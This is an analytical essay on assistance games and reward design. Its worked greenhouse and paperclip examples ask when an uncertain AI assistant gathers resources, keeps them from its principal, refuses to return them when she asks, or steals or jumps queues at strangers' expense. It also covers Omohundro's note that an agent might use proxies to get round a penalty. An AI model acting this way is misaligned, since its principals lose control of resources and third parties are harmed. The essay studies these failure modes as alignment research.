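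### Why uncertainty alone is not caution

An assistant that is unsure what its principal wants will not necessarily hold back from drastic steps. Theorem 2 in the CIRL paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows that an assistant acting alone should maximise its average reward. Such an assistant will learn nothing more about θ, so it should act as if the mean of its belief were the truth.

In the paper's example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The parameter θ, between 0 and 1, is the value of a paperclip to her, and 1 − θ is the value of a staple. The robot sees her make two staples and, from the policy it expects her to follow, infers that θ is below ⅓. If it started with a uniform prior, its belief is now spread evenly between 0 and ⅓, with a mean of ⅙. The robot then behaves exactly as if it were certain that θ was ⅙. It can make 90 items of one kind or 50 of each, and it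 makes 90 staples, which are worth 75 on average.

Before seeing what she made, the robot would have preferred to make 50 of each because the mixture is worth 50 on average, against 45 for 90 items of one kind. This choice looks prudent, but the robot would make it only for the higher average. If it could instead make 101 of one kind, worth 50.5 on average, it would choose paperclips or staples arbitrarily, even though a principal who cared only about the other kind would get nothing of value.

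The same reasoning applies when the principal may object to the assistant holding resources. In the earlier case where she names her goal at date 2, let q be the probability that she minds the assistant having gathered, and suppose that this would lower the total by 20. Gathering is now worth 9 − 20q and working is still worth 7, so the assistant gathers whenever q is below 0.1. At q = 0.09, gathering is worth 7.2, so the assistant gathers despite a 9% chance that the total will be −11. Asking her first would be better still, if asking lowered the total only slightly.

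The threshold depends on how strongly she would object and whether the assistant can undo the gathering. If she would lose 200 instead of 20, the assistant would gather only when q was below 1%. Suppose instead that it can give everything back when it hears that she minds, leaving her no worse off than if it had never gathered. It then completes an ordinary project worth 4 for a principal who minds and one worth 9 for a principal who doesn't. Gathering is worth 9 − 5q, and the assistant gathers when q is below 0.4.

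An assistant that maximises average reward therefore holds back only if it considers an objection likely or serious enough to outweigh the benefit of gathering. Being very unsure about everything else doesn't restrain it, because uncertainty about whether she wants a greenhouse or a workshop was its reason to gather.

### Where the caution in inverse reward design comes from

Some robots that are uncertain about their reward behave cautiously. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that designers often write down a reward that leaves something out. In its main example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass. She has tested it only on maps without lava, and her written reward doesn't mention lava. When the robot encounters lava, following the written reward literally could take it straight across.

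Their method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. Any reward that would have produced equally good behaviour on the training maps is a plausible candidate for her true reward. In the experiments, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, so the candidates assign lava widely different values. Lava covered 5% of each test map. Robots using the method reliably avoided it in the simpler tests, and usually did in a harder version that gave them no direct indicator of the terrain type.

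This caution does not come from the uncertainty by itself. In the appendix to *Inverse Reward Design*, the researchers explain that maximising expected reward would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve", because it amounts to planning with the mean. They therefore gave the robot a different rule. It draws a sample of possible rewards and picks the path whose worst score is highest:

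ξ\* = argmax_ξ min_w wᵀφ(ξ)

Here ξ is a path, φ(ξ) lists its features (such as how much grass it crosses), and w is one of the sampled sets of weights on those features. A stricter version takes the worst case separately at each step and was substantially more robust in the paper's comparison.

Later work on reward design confirms that uncertainty about the reward doesn't determine how an AI plans. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) adapts the same model of the designer but plans with the mean reward, and acknowledges that this ignores the uncertainty. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the cautious alternative as choosing actions whose possible rewards vary little, for example by maximising the worst case.

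In the two-date example, the worst-case rule can discourage gathering very strongly. If the principal will name her goal at date 2 and the assistant considers some principals who would mind its holdings, the worst result of gathering is −11. The worst result of working is 4, which occurs when the assistant guesses wrong at date 1 and then completes the right project. The assistant therefore chooses to work, even if q is one in a million. But if it doesn't consider any principal who would mind, gathering guarantees 9 and working guarantees only 4. Caution about the goal then gives the assistant an even stronger reason to gather, because resources insure it against guessing wrong.

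The result also depends on what the assistant compares each option with. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues point out that rewards are relative, so a worst-case planner needs a reference point, whereas a planner that maximises the average does not. In the two-date example, suppose the assistant considers principals who mind. If its reference point is working on the greenhouse, gathering could turn out 21 points worse, so it works. If its reference point is gathering, working on the greenhouse could turn out 5 points worse, so it gathers. A cautious assistant that normally invests might therefore keep investing because it considers that safe.

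The researchers tried several reference points, including the robot's initial state and its typical behaviour in training. When the reference is the initial state, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Typical training behaviour worked best in their tests, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. They expect the best choice to vary by situation. They also concede that a risk-averse robot avoids potentially good things, such as "a giant pot of gold", as well as bad ones, so a principal who would have wanted the gold misses out on it.

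### Gathering in order to learn

Instead of waiting for information to arrive, the assistant may spend resources to find out what the principal wants. In the two-date example, its best average reward is 5 if it never learns the goal, 9 if it expects to learn it at date 2, and 10 if it learns it at once. At the start, it would therefore give up as much as 4 in reward to learn the goal by date 2, and as much as 5 to learn it immediately.

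Tarsney counts cognitive self-improvement as a way to acquire information, because it lets an agent extract more from the evidence it already has. An assistant could buy computing power to build a better model of the principal, or seek access to her letters or medical records. These are themselves resources, and some give the assistant a good deal of power over her.

The wish to learn can also make other resources worth gathering. Suppose the principal will never announce her goal, but a study of her habits, costing 2, would reveal it at date 2, and only an assistant that has gathered can pay for the study. Gathering is now worth 9 − 2 = 7 and working is worth 5, so the assistant gathers, whereas without the study it would have worked. It gathers because that is the only way to learn the goal, and it would do so for any study that cost less than 4.

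An assistant can justify spending much more time learning about the reward if it expects to serve for a very long time. Defenders of assistance games have argued that an assistant with billions of years ahead of it would spend a thousand years to learn one bit about the reward, meaning the answer to a single yes-or-no question. If the value of the future is proportional to the time left, a thousand-year delay loses a millionth of the value of a billion-year future. The delay is worthwhile if there is more than a one-in-a-million chance that the answer will double the value of everything afterwards.

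The argument is meant to be reassuring, since such an assistant has a strong reason to get the reward right before it does anything drastic. The argument depends on the assistant valuing the distant future almost as much as the present. With a discount of 1% a year, a result that arrives a thousand years late keeps about 0.004% of its value. But the same arithmetic also works over a human lifetime. An assistant that expects to serve someone for 40 years should spend a day on a question if the answer has more than about a 1 in 14,600 chance of doubling the value of its help.

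This patience has mixed effects on how the assistant treats resources. While it is still learning the goal, it has a reason to put off irreversible projects. It also has a reason to protect its position and savings, so that it can still act on what it learns. If better equipment would make what it learns more reliable, it has a reason to acquire that too.

Learning eventually removes the effects of uncertainty. The LessWrong article *updated deference* argues this about attempts to keep an AI system deferential by making it unsure of its goal. The system would do better to learn the goal by observing people, and once it had learned all it could, it would have no further reason to defer to them. At that point, it also no longer needs resources to cover several possible goals, but it stops allowing for objections it has ruled out. It still has whatever it gathered while it was uncertain, and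 will use it for the goal it now attributes to the principal, whether or not it inferred that goal correctly.

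## Who ends up holding the resources, and at whose expense

An assistant that has gathered money can keep it in its own account or pay it to the principal. In the two-date example, gathering was worth 9 to an assistant that would learn the goal at date 2, assuming the assistant spends the money itself. Suppose the money is worth only 8 if the principal spends it, because she pays more for materials. Working at date 1 is still worth 7, so the best plan is for the assistant to gather the money and keep it.

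An optimal assistant keeps the resources if V\*(s_R) is greater than V\*(s_H), where s_R is the state in which the assistant holds them and s_H is the same state with the principal holding them. Who holds the resources can affect this comparison through the transition function, because one holder may be able to do more with them, or through the reward, if the principal cares who has them. If she values holding them herself at h, her custody is worth 8 + h, compared with 9 for the assistant's, so the assistant pays her when h is more than 1. If it doesn't know h, it uses the average. A 10% chance that h is 15 is enough to make it pay her, but a 10% chance that h is 8 is not.

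The difference of 1 also depends on some obstacle to moving the money. If transfers are free and instant, money in her account is at least as useful as money in the assistant's, because in an optimal pair she sends it back whenever the assistant would spend it better. Any h above zero then makes it better for her to hold the money. But the principal in an optimal pair never squanders the money or forgets to return it, so an assistant built around a more realistic model of people may have a reason to keep the money in its own account.

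One advantage of the principal holding the resources is that she knows what she wants. When the assistant had no chance of learning the goal, its best option was to work, which was worth 5. If it can gather resources and then pay her, that plan is worth 8, because she will spend the money on the right project. An assistant that can't find out what she wants therefore has a reason to make her richer. If it has a chance r of learning the goal by date 2, keeping the resources is worth 4.5 + 4.5r, so it pays her unless r is above about 78%. The reason to pay her is weaker if she might make mistakes. If she has a probability m of wasting everything, paying her is worth 8(1 − m), and an assistant that never learns the goal goes back to working once m is above 37.5%.

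### Helping the principal stay in control

Some researchers want a good assistant to help its user control resources. In *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano (2017) writes that he would like AI systems to help him "acquire resources and remain in effective control of them". He also wants them to help him find and correct the AI's mistakes, stay informed about what it does, make better decisions and keep his AI systems helpful in all these ways. He calls an agent with these properties corrigible, though other discussions often use the word for narrower behaviour such as respecting an off switch.

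Effective control is different from ownership. The principal effectively controls an account in the assistant's name if the assistant spends the money as she directs. She doesn't control an account in her own name if she signs whatever the assistant puts in front of her.

Christiano expects this kind of help from an "act-based" agent, which acts on the user's short-term preferences. People generally want to stay in control, so such an agent will leave them in control without any special mechanism. He worries more about an agent that shares the user's long-term values and defers to her only as a means of achieving them, and he warns that small errors could turn a CIRL assistant into her adversary.

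Defenders of assistance games claim that a well-specified assistant would do many of the things on Christiano's list, although it might not let the principal switch it off. "Well-specified" means that the reward space and the model linking her behaviour to her wishes are exactly right, and they concede that nobody knows how to achieve this. The two-date example supports the claim that the assistant would acquire resources for her benefit. It gives less support to the claim that she would stay in control of them. The assistant leaves the resources with her only if she can do more with them or values holding them enough to make up for the loss. If she would like to hold them but values that at only 0.5, the assistant keeps them, and she is better off by her own reward.

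### Handing resources over on request

The principal might also ask for the resources. In an online discussion of corrigibility, a defender of assistance games argued that a CIRL program could plan effectively while still accepting many kinds of correction and giving people resources when they asked, at least in the short run. The defender took this as evidence against the view that corrigibility is unnatural for a capable planner.

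A critic replied that such a program would accept corrections only while it had less common sense than the people correcting it. A more capable program could decide that a request was against the person's real interests and that she would understand later. The defender answered that whether the AI accepts corrections depends on whether people have information it lacks, which they can have even if the AI is much smarter. When a child cries in pain, for example, a parent stops doing whatever is hurting the child. The critic pointed out that parents also overrule their children when they think they know better, and that a very capable AI would probably be better than parents at guessing what is good for the people in its care.

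Whether the assistant hands over resources when the principal asks for them depends on how strongly the request indicates that she values holding them. Suppose that holding them is worth either 5 or nothing to her, and that the assistant can do 1 better with them than she can. The assistant initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the value is 5. The average is 0.5, which is less than 1, so it keeps the resources. Then she asks for them. If she would certainly ask when holding them is worth 5 to her, and would ask on a whim 5% of the time when it is worth nothing, her request raises the probability of 5 to about 69%. The average is now about 3.4, which is more than 1, so the assistant hands them over.

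But if the assistant initially sees only a 1 in 1,000 chance that she values custody, the same request raises that probability to about 2% and the average to about 0.1, so the assistant refuses. With these numbers, it complies only if its initial probability is above about 1.2%. The defender is therefore right while the assistant is still unsure of her wishes, but the critic is right once it is almost certain of them. Greater intelligence matters mainly because it may help the assistant become certain sooner.

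### Gathering because rivals do

The assistant may need to gather resources because other AI systems are gathering them. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) considers a future in which some AI systems pursue goals that people don't share. He assumes that whatever strategy such a system uses to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size can use an analogous one to capture a similar amount of "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its holders can use it for whatever they later decide they want.

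The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory, where "stealing" a strategy means using one that an opponent could have used. In some games, this possibility shows that the first player cannot be at a disadvantage. Christiano expects the aligned AI to find a strategy in the same way that its rival did, but with the aim of gaining flexible influence for its users. He does not imagine it watching the rival and copying its moves.

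The greenhouse example shows how rivals can create a reason to gather. Suppose again that other households' investments triple the price of glass by the second round, but that nobody can build before then. If the assistant leaves its one unit of money alone, it can buy only a third as much glass as it could have at the start, so it has to invest and triple its money just to buy the original amount.

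In the comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai objects that respecting a user's short-term preferences is in fundamental tension with competing successfully over the long term. People make many mistakes that an ideal strategist would avoid. An AI that respects those mistakes will do much worse than one that understands the user's goals and plans directly for those goals, especially if unaligned AIs are ready to exploit the mistakes. One such mistake is failing to understand a complicated strategy, and it is unclear how a user could "steal" a strategy she cannot understand.

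Christiano replies that by a short-term preference he means something closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than to an instruction to start a car company because car companies are profitable. Wei Dai answers that Christiano's earlier writing describes much narrower preferences, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Wei Dai suspects that Christiano uses the term for narrow preferences when arguing that the AI is safe and for broad ones when arguing that it is competitive.

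Christiano replies that the narrow versions were designs for a step in training and were never meant to exceed their overseers' abilities. The deployed AI would learn from a still smarter AI, and its judgments about resources would reflect everything that unaligned AIs know about which resources are useful. He also says he means what people would want in the short term after reflection. A user may not be able to tell which resources will help her, or even whether she is in control, but she can still want her AI to gather useful resources and leave her in control of them.

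This reply allows the AI to use a strategy its user doesn't understand, but the AI then has to judge what she would want if she understood more. Another commenter, riceissa, points out that people often change their minds when they reflect, so an AI that follows their reflective preferences may make them unhappy now. Christiano agrees that it is debatable whether any process of reflection captures what a person actually wants. For example, someone might become selfish after reflecting.

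An assistance game gives short-term preferences no special status, because a single θ covers everything the principal wants. If θ stands for what she would want overall, the assistant will use a strategy she doesn't understand whenever that strategy brings more reward. Competition can then increase the reward lost when she holds the resources herself. Suppose that rivals exploit her slower decisions, so that the resources are worth only 3 in her hands instead of 8, while the assistant can still get 9 from them. The assistant will now hand them over only if she values holding them at more than 6, up from 1.

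Letting the person control the resources may also harm her interests, because she can give them away. Christiano says he is particularly concerned that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. An assistant that foresaw this would have a reason to keep the resources from her, even if she asked for them.

### When other people bear the cost

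In the basic game, other people's losses count only if the principal cares about them, so the assistant may gather resources at their expense. Suppose that in the two-date example it gathers by buying all the local timber, and the principal's neighbour loses 10 because he can't repair his roof. If she gives his losses a weight of w relative to her own, gathering is worth 9 − 10w to her and working is worth 7, so the assistant gathers when w is below 0.2. If it does, she and her neighbour together are 8 worse off than if it had worked.

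Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2016 CIRL paper, discusses this problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The economist Robin Hanson's review, *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020), quotes the relevant passages. Russell imagines a robot called Robbie that pays attention only to the preferences of its owner, Harriet. If Harriet doesn't care about anyone else, Robbie might steal from online bank accounts for her. Making her strictly liable for what he does would only give him a reason to avoid detection. Even if we could prevent outright crimes, he would jump queues and find many other legal ways to benefit her at other people's expense. Russell thinks humans usually leave such loopholes alone because they understand the moral principles behind the rules or aren't ingenious enough to find them, but a loyal robot might find them without understanding those principles.

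Russell concludes that Robbie must also take other people's preferences into account. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he therefore says that a machine's only objective should be to realise "human preferences", without limiting them to its owner's. But he recognises that nobody would buy a robot that cared equally about everyone, since it would spend most of its time helping strangers. He suggests that Robbie could have some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps related to what she paid for him, or that society could compensate her when Robbie helps other people.

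Hanson objects that any extra weight on Harriet could still lead Robbie to steal or jump queues for her. The objection is strongest when theft only moves money from one person to another. If a stranger loses what Harriet gains, any weight on her above 1 makes the theft worthwhile, provided it does no other harm. The timber purchase is harder to justify because the neighbour loses 10 and Harriet gains only 2. Robbie would buy the timber only if he gave her more than five times the neighbour's weight. A modest extra weight on Harriet can therefore rule out very wasteful ways of gathering resources while still allowing simple transfers.

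One reader of the review suggested a utility function that penalises Robbie heavily for making strangers worse off than they are now but doesn't reward him equally for making them better off. He could then work full-time for Harriet and still refuse to rob anyone. The designers would have to define the status quo, much as the worst-case planner in *Inverse Reward Design* needed a reference point. If they count Harriet's expected profits as part of the status quo, Robbie may protect those profits at a stranger's expense.

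Hanson also thinks Russell imagines a world in which only Harriet has an advanced robot. If most people have one, the other robots will watch for theft and abuse of social rules, and coordinate to discourage both. He therefore expects no more cheating from smart robot servants than from smart human ones. This monitoring would protect the neighbour with the damaged roof if he had an assistant about as capable as Harriet's, but not if he couldn't afford one. It would also be less effective against lawful gathering of resources, unless the robots could agree on new rules.

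Even well-matched assistants can leave all their principals worse off than they need to be. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) distinguishes control problems, in which an agent doesn't act according to its principal's objective, from cooperation problems, in which agents serve their principals faithfully but still fail to reach a good joint outcome. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6 to each, and a beachfront road, worth 2. If both take the motorway, each loses 3 to congestion, and if both take the beachfront road, each loses 2. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If one had taken the beachfront road, the total would have been 8 instead of 6, and the passengers could have shared the gain by taking turns. The same thing can happen when every household's assistant invests and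 the only result is a higher price for glass.

### One assistant for several people

An alternative is to count the other people as principals too. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study an assistant that serves N people, each with a private reward. A social welfare function combines these rewards into the assistant's objective. The utilitarian version adds them up, while the egalitarian version takes the reward of whoever is worst off. If the neighbour is a principal, buying up the timber is worth 9 − 10 = −1 under the utilitarian sum, compared with 7 for working, so the assistant doesn't buy it. But people outside the group still count only if someone inside it cares about them. Like a single principal's reward, the sum also gives no weight to who holds the resources in itself, so it is highest when they go to whoever can produce the most total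 reward with them.

Adding principals removes one of the basic game's main advantages. The assistant tries to maximise everyone's combined reward, but each person wants to maximise her own, so she may gain by misleading it. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by Allan Gibbard about voting. They call a rule for turning people's demonstrations into the assistant's behaviour "straightforward" if each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. If people care little about the demonstrations themselves, a deterministic rule can be straightforward only if it allows just two possible outcomes or lets one person decide. The basic assistance game meets the second condition because it has only one principal.

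They tested whether people would have a reason to mislead the assistant in practice, using a small gridworld with three features that people could like or dislike. The assistant combined two simulated people's demonstrations and inferred a single reward from them. One person gave the features weights of 0.9, 1 and 0. When the other person cared only about the first feature, an honest demonstration was her best choice. When she cared only about the third, so that their wishes conflicted, she did better with a demonstration that misrepresented her preferences. A follow-up, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), shows that people can find the best misleading demonstration against this kind of assistant quickly, in polynomial time. They usually benefit from exaggerating how much they like or dislike something.

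Their remedy is to make the demonstrations matter to the people who give them. Someone who prefers apple trees to a greenhouse might pretend on a form to hate greenhouses, but she is less likely to tear down a greenhouse she enjoys using. In the follow-up, β measures how much a person cares about the direct results of her demonstration compared with what the assistant does afterwards. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, every rule becomes straightforward once β is greater than M. For example, if each person makes only one choice, lying loses her at least one unit of reward, multiplied by β, and gains her at most M from the assistant.

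Fickinger and colleagues consider a vote among three people with three options, in which the most popular option wins and ties are broken at random. A third of the possible preferences are open to manipulation when β is 0, but only a ninth when β is 1. They call a game "collegial" if people earn enough of their reward through their own actions to make honesty worthwhile.

This gives people a reason to keep some resources themselves, even if the assistant could use everything more productively. In the original paper by Fickinger and colleagues, the weight on the demonstrations rises as people give more of them and falls as the assistant acts more often. If the assistant holds all the money and does all the work, people depend on what it decides to give them and lose almost nothing by exaggerating their needs, which makes it harder for the assistant to learn what they want. An assistant that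 took this into account might leave resources with people who would get less out of them, because how they used those resources would be better evidence of their preferences.

Who holds the resources matters more directly in Heitzig and Potham's proposal, which makes human power the AI's objective. Their AI scores a situation by how many possible goals each person could achieve, with extra weight on people who can achieve few, and does not infer which goals people actually have. Money in the AI's account counts only to the extent that it helps people achieve their possible goals, and moving options from someone who has few to someone who has many lowers the score.

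## Whether the reward can express a wish about the assistant's power

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) to be any real-valued function of the state, both actions and θ. The reward can therefore express a dislike of powerful assistants, as long as whatever the principal dislikes appears in the state or in either player's action.

### What each part of the reward can carry

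The state can carry a dislike of the assistant's holdings. In the greenhouse example, let θ be a pair (b, κ). Here b is the building the principal wants, and κ is how much she minds each unit of money that the assistant has in its account at the start of a round. One possible reward is

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; b, κ) = u_b(s, aᴴ, aᴿ) − κ · m_R(s)

where u_b is the number of units of work that go into building b this round and m_R(s) is the money in the assistant's account. If the assistant knows b and κ, its plans have these totals:

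| Plan | Total | κ = 0 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend the one unit at once | 1 − κ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Invest and keep the three units until it builds | 2.7 − 3.7κ | 2.7 | 0.85 | −1 |
| Invest and pay the three units to the principal, who builds | 2.7 − κ | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Learn bricklaying, then build with one unit | 2.7 − 1.9κ | 2.7 | 1.75 | 0.8 |

When κ is 0, the last three plans tie, as they did when the reward counted only work on the building. For any κ above 0, the assistant's best plan is to pay her. If it can't pay her or learn bricklaying, it invests only when κ is below about 0.63.

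A principal who minds the assistant holding money doesn't necessarily want it herself. The assistant could avoid the κ penalty by giving the money to her neighbour, but that wouldn't help a principal who valued holding it herself, which was the wish that h measured in the earlier custody example. The penalty also doesn't have to be proportional to the assistant's holdings. She might mind only when the assistant has more money than she does, and a function of the state can express that if the state records both accounts. The reward above doesn't penalise the assistant's new skill at bricklaying, because m_R counts only money. If she minds the assistant's skills too, the state has to record them.

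Because the reward can depend on the assistant's action, it can penalise particular ways of acquiring things. Suppose the assistant could steal from the neighbour, which would leave it with three units next round, just as investing would. If the state records only the money, both actions lead to the same state, but the reward can still subtract d in the round when the assistant steals. With κ at 0, stealing is worth 2.7 − d and investing is worth 2.7, so the assistant invests if d is above 0. If it can't invest, it steals when d is below 1.7.

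Penalising one act leaves open other ways to reach the same result. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro considers giving an AI system a revulsion to changing its own code. He thinks such a system might build proxy agents to run the changed code for it. If the principal objects to theft itself, the reward should penalise every form of it, including hiring a thief. If she objects instead to the assistant having so much money, the reward should penalise it for having that much, however it got the money.

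The reward can include the principal's pleasure in doing things herself, because it can depend on her own action. Suppose either player can build in the second round. The assistant would get three units of work out of the money and she would get only two, but she would also get enjoyment worth e from building. The assistant should leave the job to her if e is more than 1. Because the reward depends on both actions together, it can also make her enjoyment depend on the assistant keeping out of the way. None of this limits the assistant's power, however, because it could let her do the building while still owning the brickworks.

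### Wishes that a model could include but doesn't

The paperclip and staple example in the CIRL paper has no place for a wish about the robot's power. Its state is a triple (pₛ, qₛ, t), which records how many paperclips and staples the principal owns and which round it is. An action (pₐ, qₐ) makes pₐ paperclips and qₐ staples. With θ between 0 and 1 as before, the reward is

R(s, (pₐ, qₐ); θ) = θpₐ + (1 − θ)qₐ

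The principal can make two items in her turn, while the robot makes either 90 or 100. Someone might well mind having a machine that makes 50 times as much as she can, but no value of θ represents that preference. Neither θ nor 1 − θ is ever negative, so making more items never lowers the reward. The state also doesn't record what the robot owns.

Adding a dislike of the robot's capacity to this reward would not change what the robot does. Its capacity is the same in every state, so the dislike would subtract the same amount from the value of every plan. A dislike of large output could make the robot choose 90 items instead of 100, but it cannot make fewer than 90. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to study teaching, and leaving capacity out of the reward is harmless for that purpose, but it would matter if the robot could buy a second machine.

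The reward space in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* is much larger. If the state records the assistant's money, some of the possible principals dislike every unit of it and others like every unit. The earlier calculation with q, the probability that she minds, shows that including principals who dislike it isn't enough, because their weight in the prior also matters. If the prior draws the reward of each state independently from the same distribution, the likes and dislikes cancel out on average, so the wish has no effect on average reward until the principal announces it.

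This reward space still excludes objections to actions, because the reward depends only on the current state. A designer could work around this by recording the assistant's last action in the state and penalizing it one round later. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of d/0.9 in the next round has the same effect as a penalty of d now. This method doesn't work for the principal's pleasure in building, because recording her actions in the state would break the game's rule that her actions never affect the state.

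### Whether power itself can be a reward term

The assistant's power depends on what it could do next, which its current holdings don't fully determine. Suppose the assistant has three units in an account, and the bank pays out only if the principal countersigns. The assistant has less power than if it could spend the money alone, but the penalty κ · m_R(s) is the same in both cases because it depends only on holdings. The difference in power comes from the transition function.

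*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls a task "modal" if it depends on what is possible as well as on what happens. One example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state, whether or not it ever does. A principal might similarly want to be able to take her money back at any time.

They define a modal reward as a function R◇(s, a, τ), where τ is the transition function. The same action in the same state can therefore earn different amounts in different environments. Attainable utility preservation, the method behind the conservative agent in the gridworld tests, has a penalty of this kind:

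R_AUP(s, a) = R_env(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Q\*ᵢ(s, a) − Q\*ᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here R_env is the ordinary reward, λ scales the penalty, ∅ means doing nothing, and n is the number of other goals. Q\*ᵢ is the best total the agent could achieve for goal i after the given action. In the greenhouse example, suppose the assistant can also leave its unit untouched. It could then achieve 0.9 for either building, compared with 2.7 if it invests, so the penalty for investing is 1.8λ. If investing only doubled the money, the penalty for the same action in the same state would be 0.9λ.

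Skalse and Abate prove two things about modal rewards (Theorem 3). First, for any modal reward R◇ and any one transition function τ, there is an ordinary reward that ranks all policies in the same order as R◇. This is true because, once τ is fixed, R◇ assigns a number to each state and action, and those numbers can be used as the ordinary reward. Second, no single ordinary reward matches R◇'s ranking for every transition function, unless R◇ is "vacuous". This follows almost directly from the definition, since a modal reward is vacuous if some single ordinary reward would produce the same rankings in every environment.

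An assistance game has only one transition function, so power can be a term in its reward. For example, let P(s) be the most work that the assistant could put into a building this round without the principal's help. P is 3 if the assistant can spend three units alone and 0 if the principal has to countersign. P is also 3 if the assistant has only one unit but has learned bricklaying, so a penalty of κ · P(s) covers the skill that a penalty on money missed.

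Skalse and Abate don't think this is good enough. Someone who knows the environment in detail has to work out the reward for each state, but reinforcement learning is largely meant to let agents pursue tasks in environments they don't know. This objection is weak against the formal game, which nobody can solve without its transition function, but much stronger for a real assistant working in changing conditions. If the bank stops asking for a countersignature, a reward calculated under the old rule will still give P as 0 for an account that the assistant can now empty by itself.

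Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove a related result in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Theorem 4.7). For some tasks, a reward can express the task in each of several environments that share the same states and actions, but no single reward can express it in all of them. Recording the bank's rule in the state would solve the problem in the example, because an account with a countersignature and one without would then be different states, but the designer would have to think of that rule in advance.

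Any measure of the assistant's power also needs an assumption about what the principal will do. The countersigned account gives the assistant no power if she refuses to sign, but as much power as an account of its own if she signs whatever the assistant gives her. Turner and colleagues' POWER concerns a single agent, so it does not settle what to assume about the principal.

### What a Markovian reward cannot express

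The reward in an assistance game is scalar (a single number) and Markovian (it depends on the current state and actions but not on earlier ones). Once θ is known, the game is an ordinary planning problem, so results about a single agent's reward also apply to the reward for each θ.

Suppose the principal has two aims, a large greenhouse and an assistant with little money. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markovian reward can rank policies by several aims only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum of the separate rewards (Theorem 1). The greenhouse reward is such a sum, and it subtracts κ for each unit of money the assistant holds. This penalty doesn't cap the assistant's holdings, so at κ = 0.5, an assistant that must keep what it invests will hold three units if money triples and ten if it grows tenfold.

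She could set a ceiling by heavily penalizing every state in which the account exceeds five units. But she might want the largest greenhouse possible while keeping the assistant's average holdings within a limit. No Markovian reward on the same states ranks policies this way, except in special cases, such as when every policy meets the limit. The same is true if she wants any reduction in average holdings, however small, to take priority over any improvement in the greenhouse, unless the two aims always agree or always conflict.

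These results depend on how expressing a task is defined. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including bad ones, because the best policy in a complex environment is often impossible to find. If the reward only had to make one chosen policy optimal, a Markovian reward could do so for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state.

An assistance game gives another reason to look beyond the best policy, because an uncertain assistant averages over possible principals. Suppose the assistant has to keep whatever it invests, and it thinks there is a 10% chance that its principal minds its holdings. If she does mind, her best policy is for the assistant to spend its money at once, whether her κ is 1 or 20. But the average κ is 0.1 in the first case and 2 in the second. The threshold is about 0.63, so the assistant invests in the first case and spends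 at once in the second. A reward can therefore identify the right policy for her and still misrepresent how much she minds.

Caution about the total is hard to express for a similar reason. In the greenhouse example, the assistant would accept up to about a 63% chance of losing the money. If the reward were the square root of the units built, it would accept only about 36%, because investing would be worth 0.9 × √3 × (1 − p), where p is the chance of failure. This works because the assistant builds only once. If it built in several rounds, the sum of the square roots would not equal the square root of the total.

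Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions in the same order, the total from one is the total from the other, rescaled and shifted (Theorem 2). A second reward therefore can't reproduce the standard forms of risk aversion about the first. They note that the result can fail if the rankings cover only the sequences possible in a particular environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where each state has only one possible past, a suitable second reward can transform the first reward's total in any way.

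Abel and colleagues study three other ways to describe a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each, they prove that there are tasks and environments for which no Markovian reward can express the task (Theorem 4.1). One such task is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is, when the state records only the agent's position.

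Another of their examples applies to how a principal and an assistant might divide authority. Suppose the assistant sometimes faces decisions about money and sometimes about the house, and can either make each decision or leave it to the principal. She wants it to handle one kind of decision and leave the other to her, but she doesn't mind which. If a Markovian reward made both arrangements optimal, deciding and deferring would have to be equally good for money matters, and also for house matters. It would then also be optimal for the assistant to decide everything, which she doesn't want.

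In small random environments, Abel and colleagues found that Markovian rewards could not express some randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in nearly every setting they tried. The rewards could express fewer of these sets when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Random sets of policies are not much like people's wishes, so we can't infer from this how often a reward would fail to express a real wish. The researchers also give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward in a finite environment, or showing that none exists. A designer who could list the acceptable ways to divide authority could use this method to check whether a reward can express them.

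### Which problems a larger state would solve

A larger state can solve the problem of divided authority. If the state records how the assistant handled the last decision of each kind, the reward can penalise the assistant for taking over both kinds of decision or leaving both to the person. In a game with a fixed number of rounds, the state can record the whole history. The environment is then a tree, and the reward in the last round can depend on everything that has happened.

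Recording everything means that the number of histories to distinguish grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The greenhouse example has six combinations of actions per round, so a ten-round version would have about 60 million possible histories. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason to study Markovian rewards and leave rewards based on history for later work. A reward machine reduces the problem by adding a small automaton to the reward to track only the events that matter. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines can produce some rankings of policies that Markovian rewards can't.

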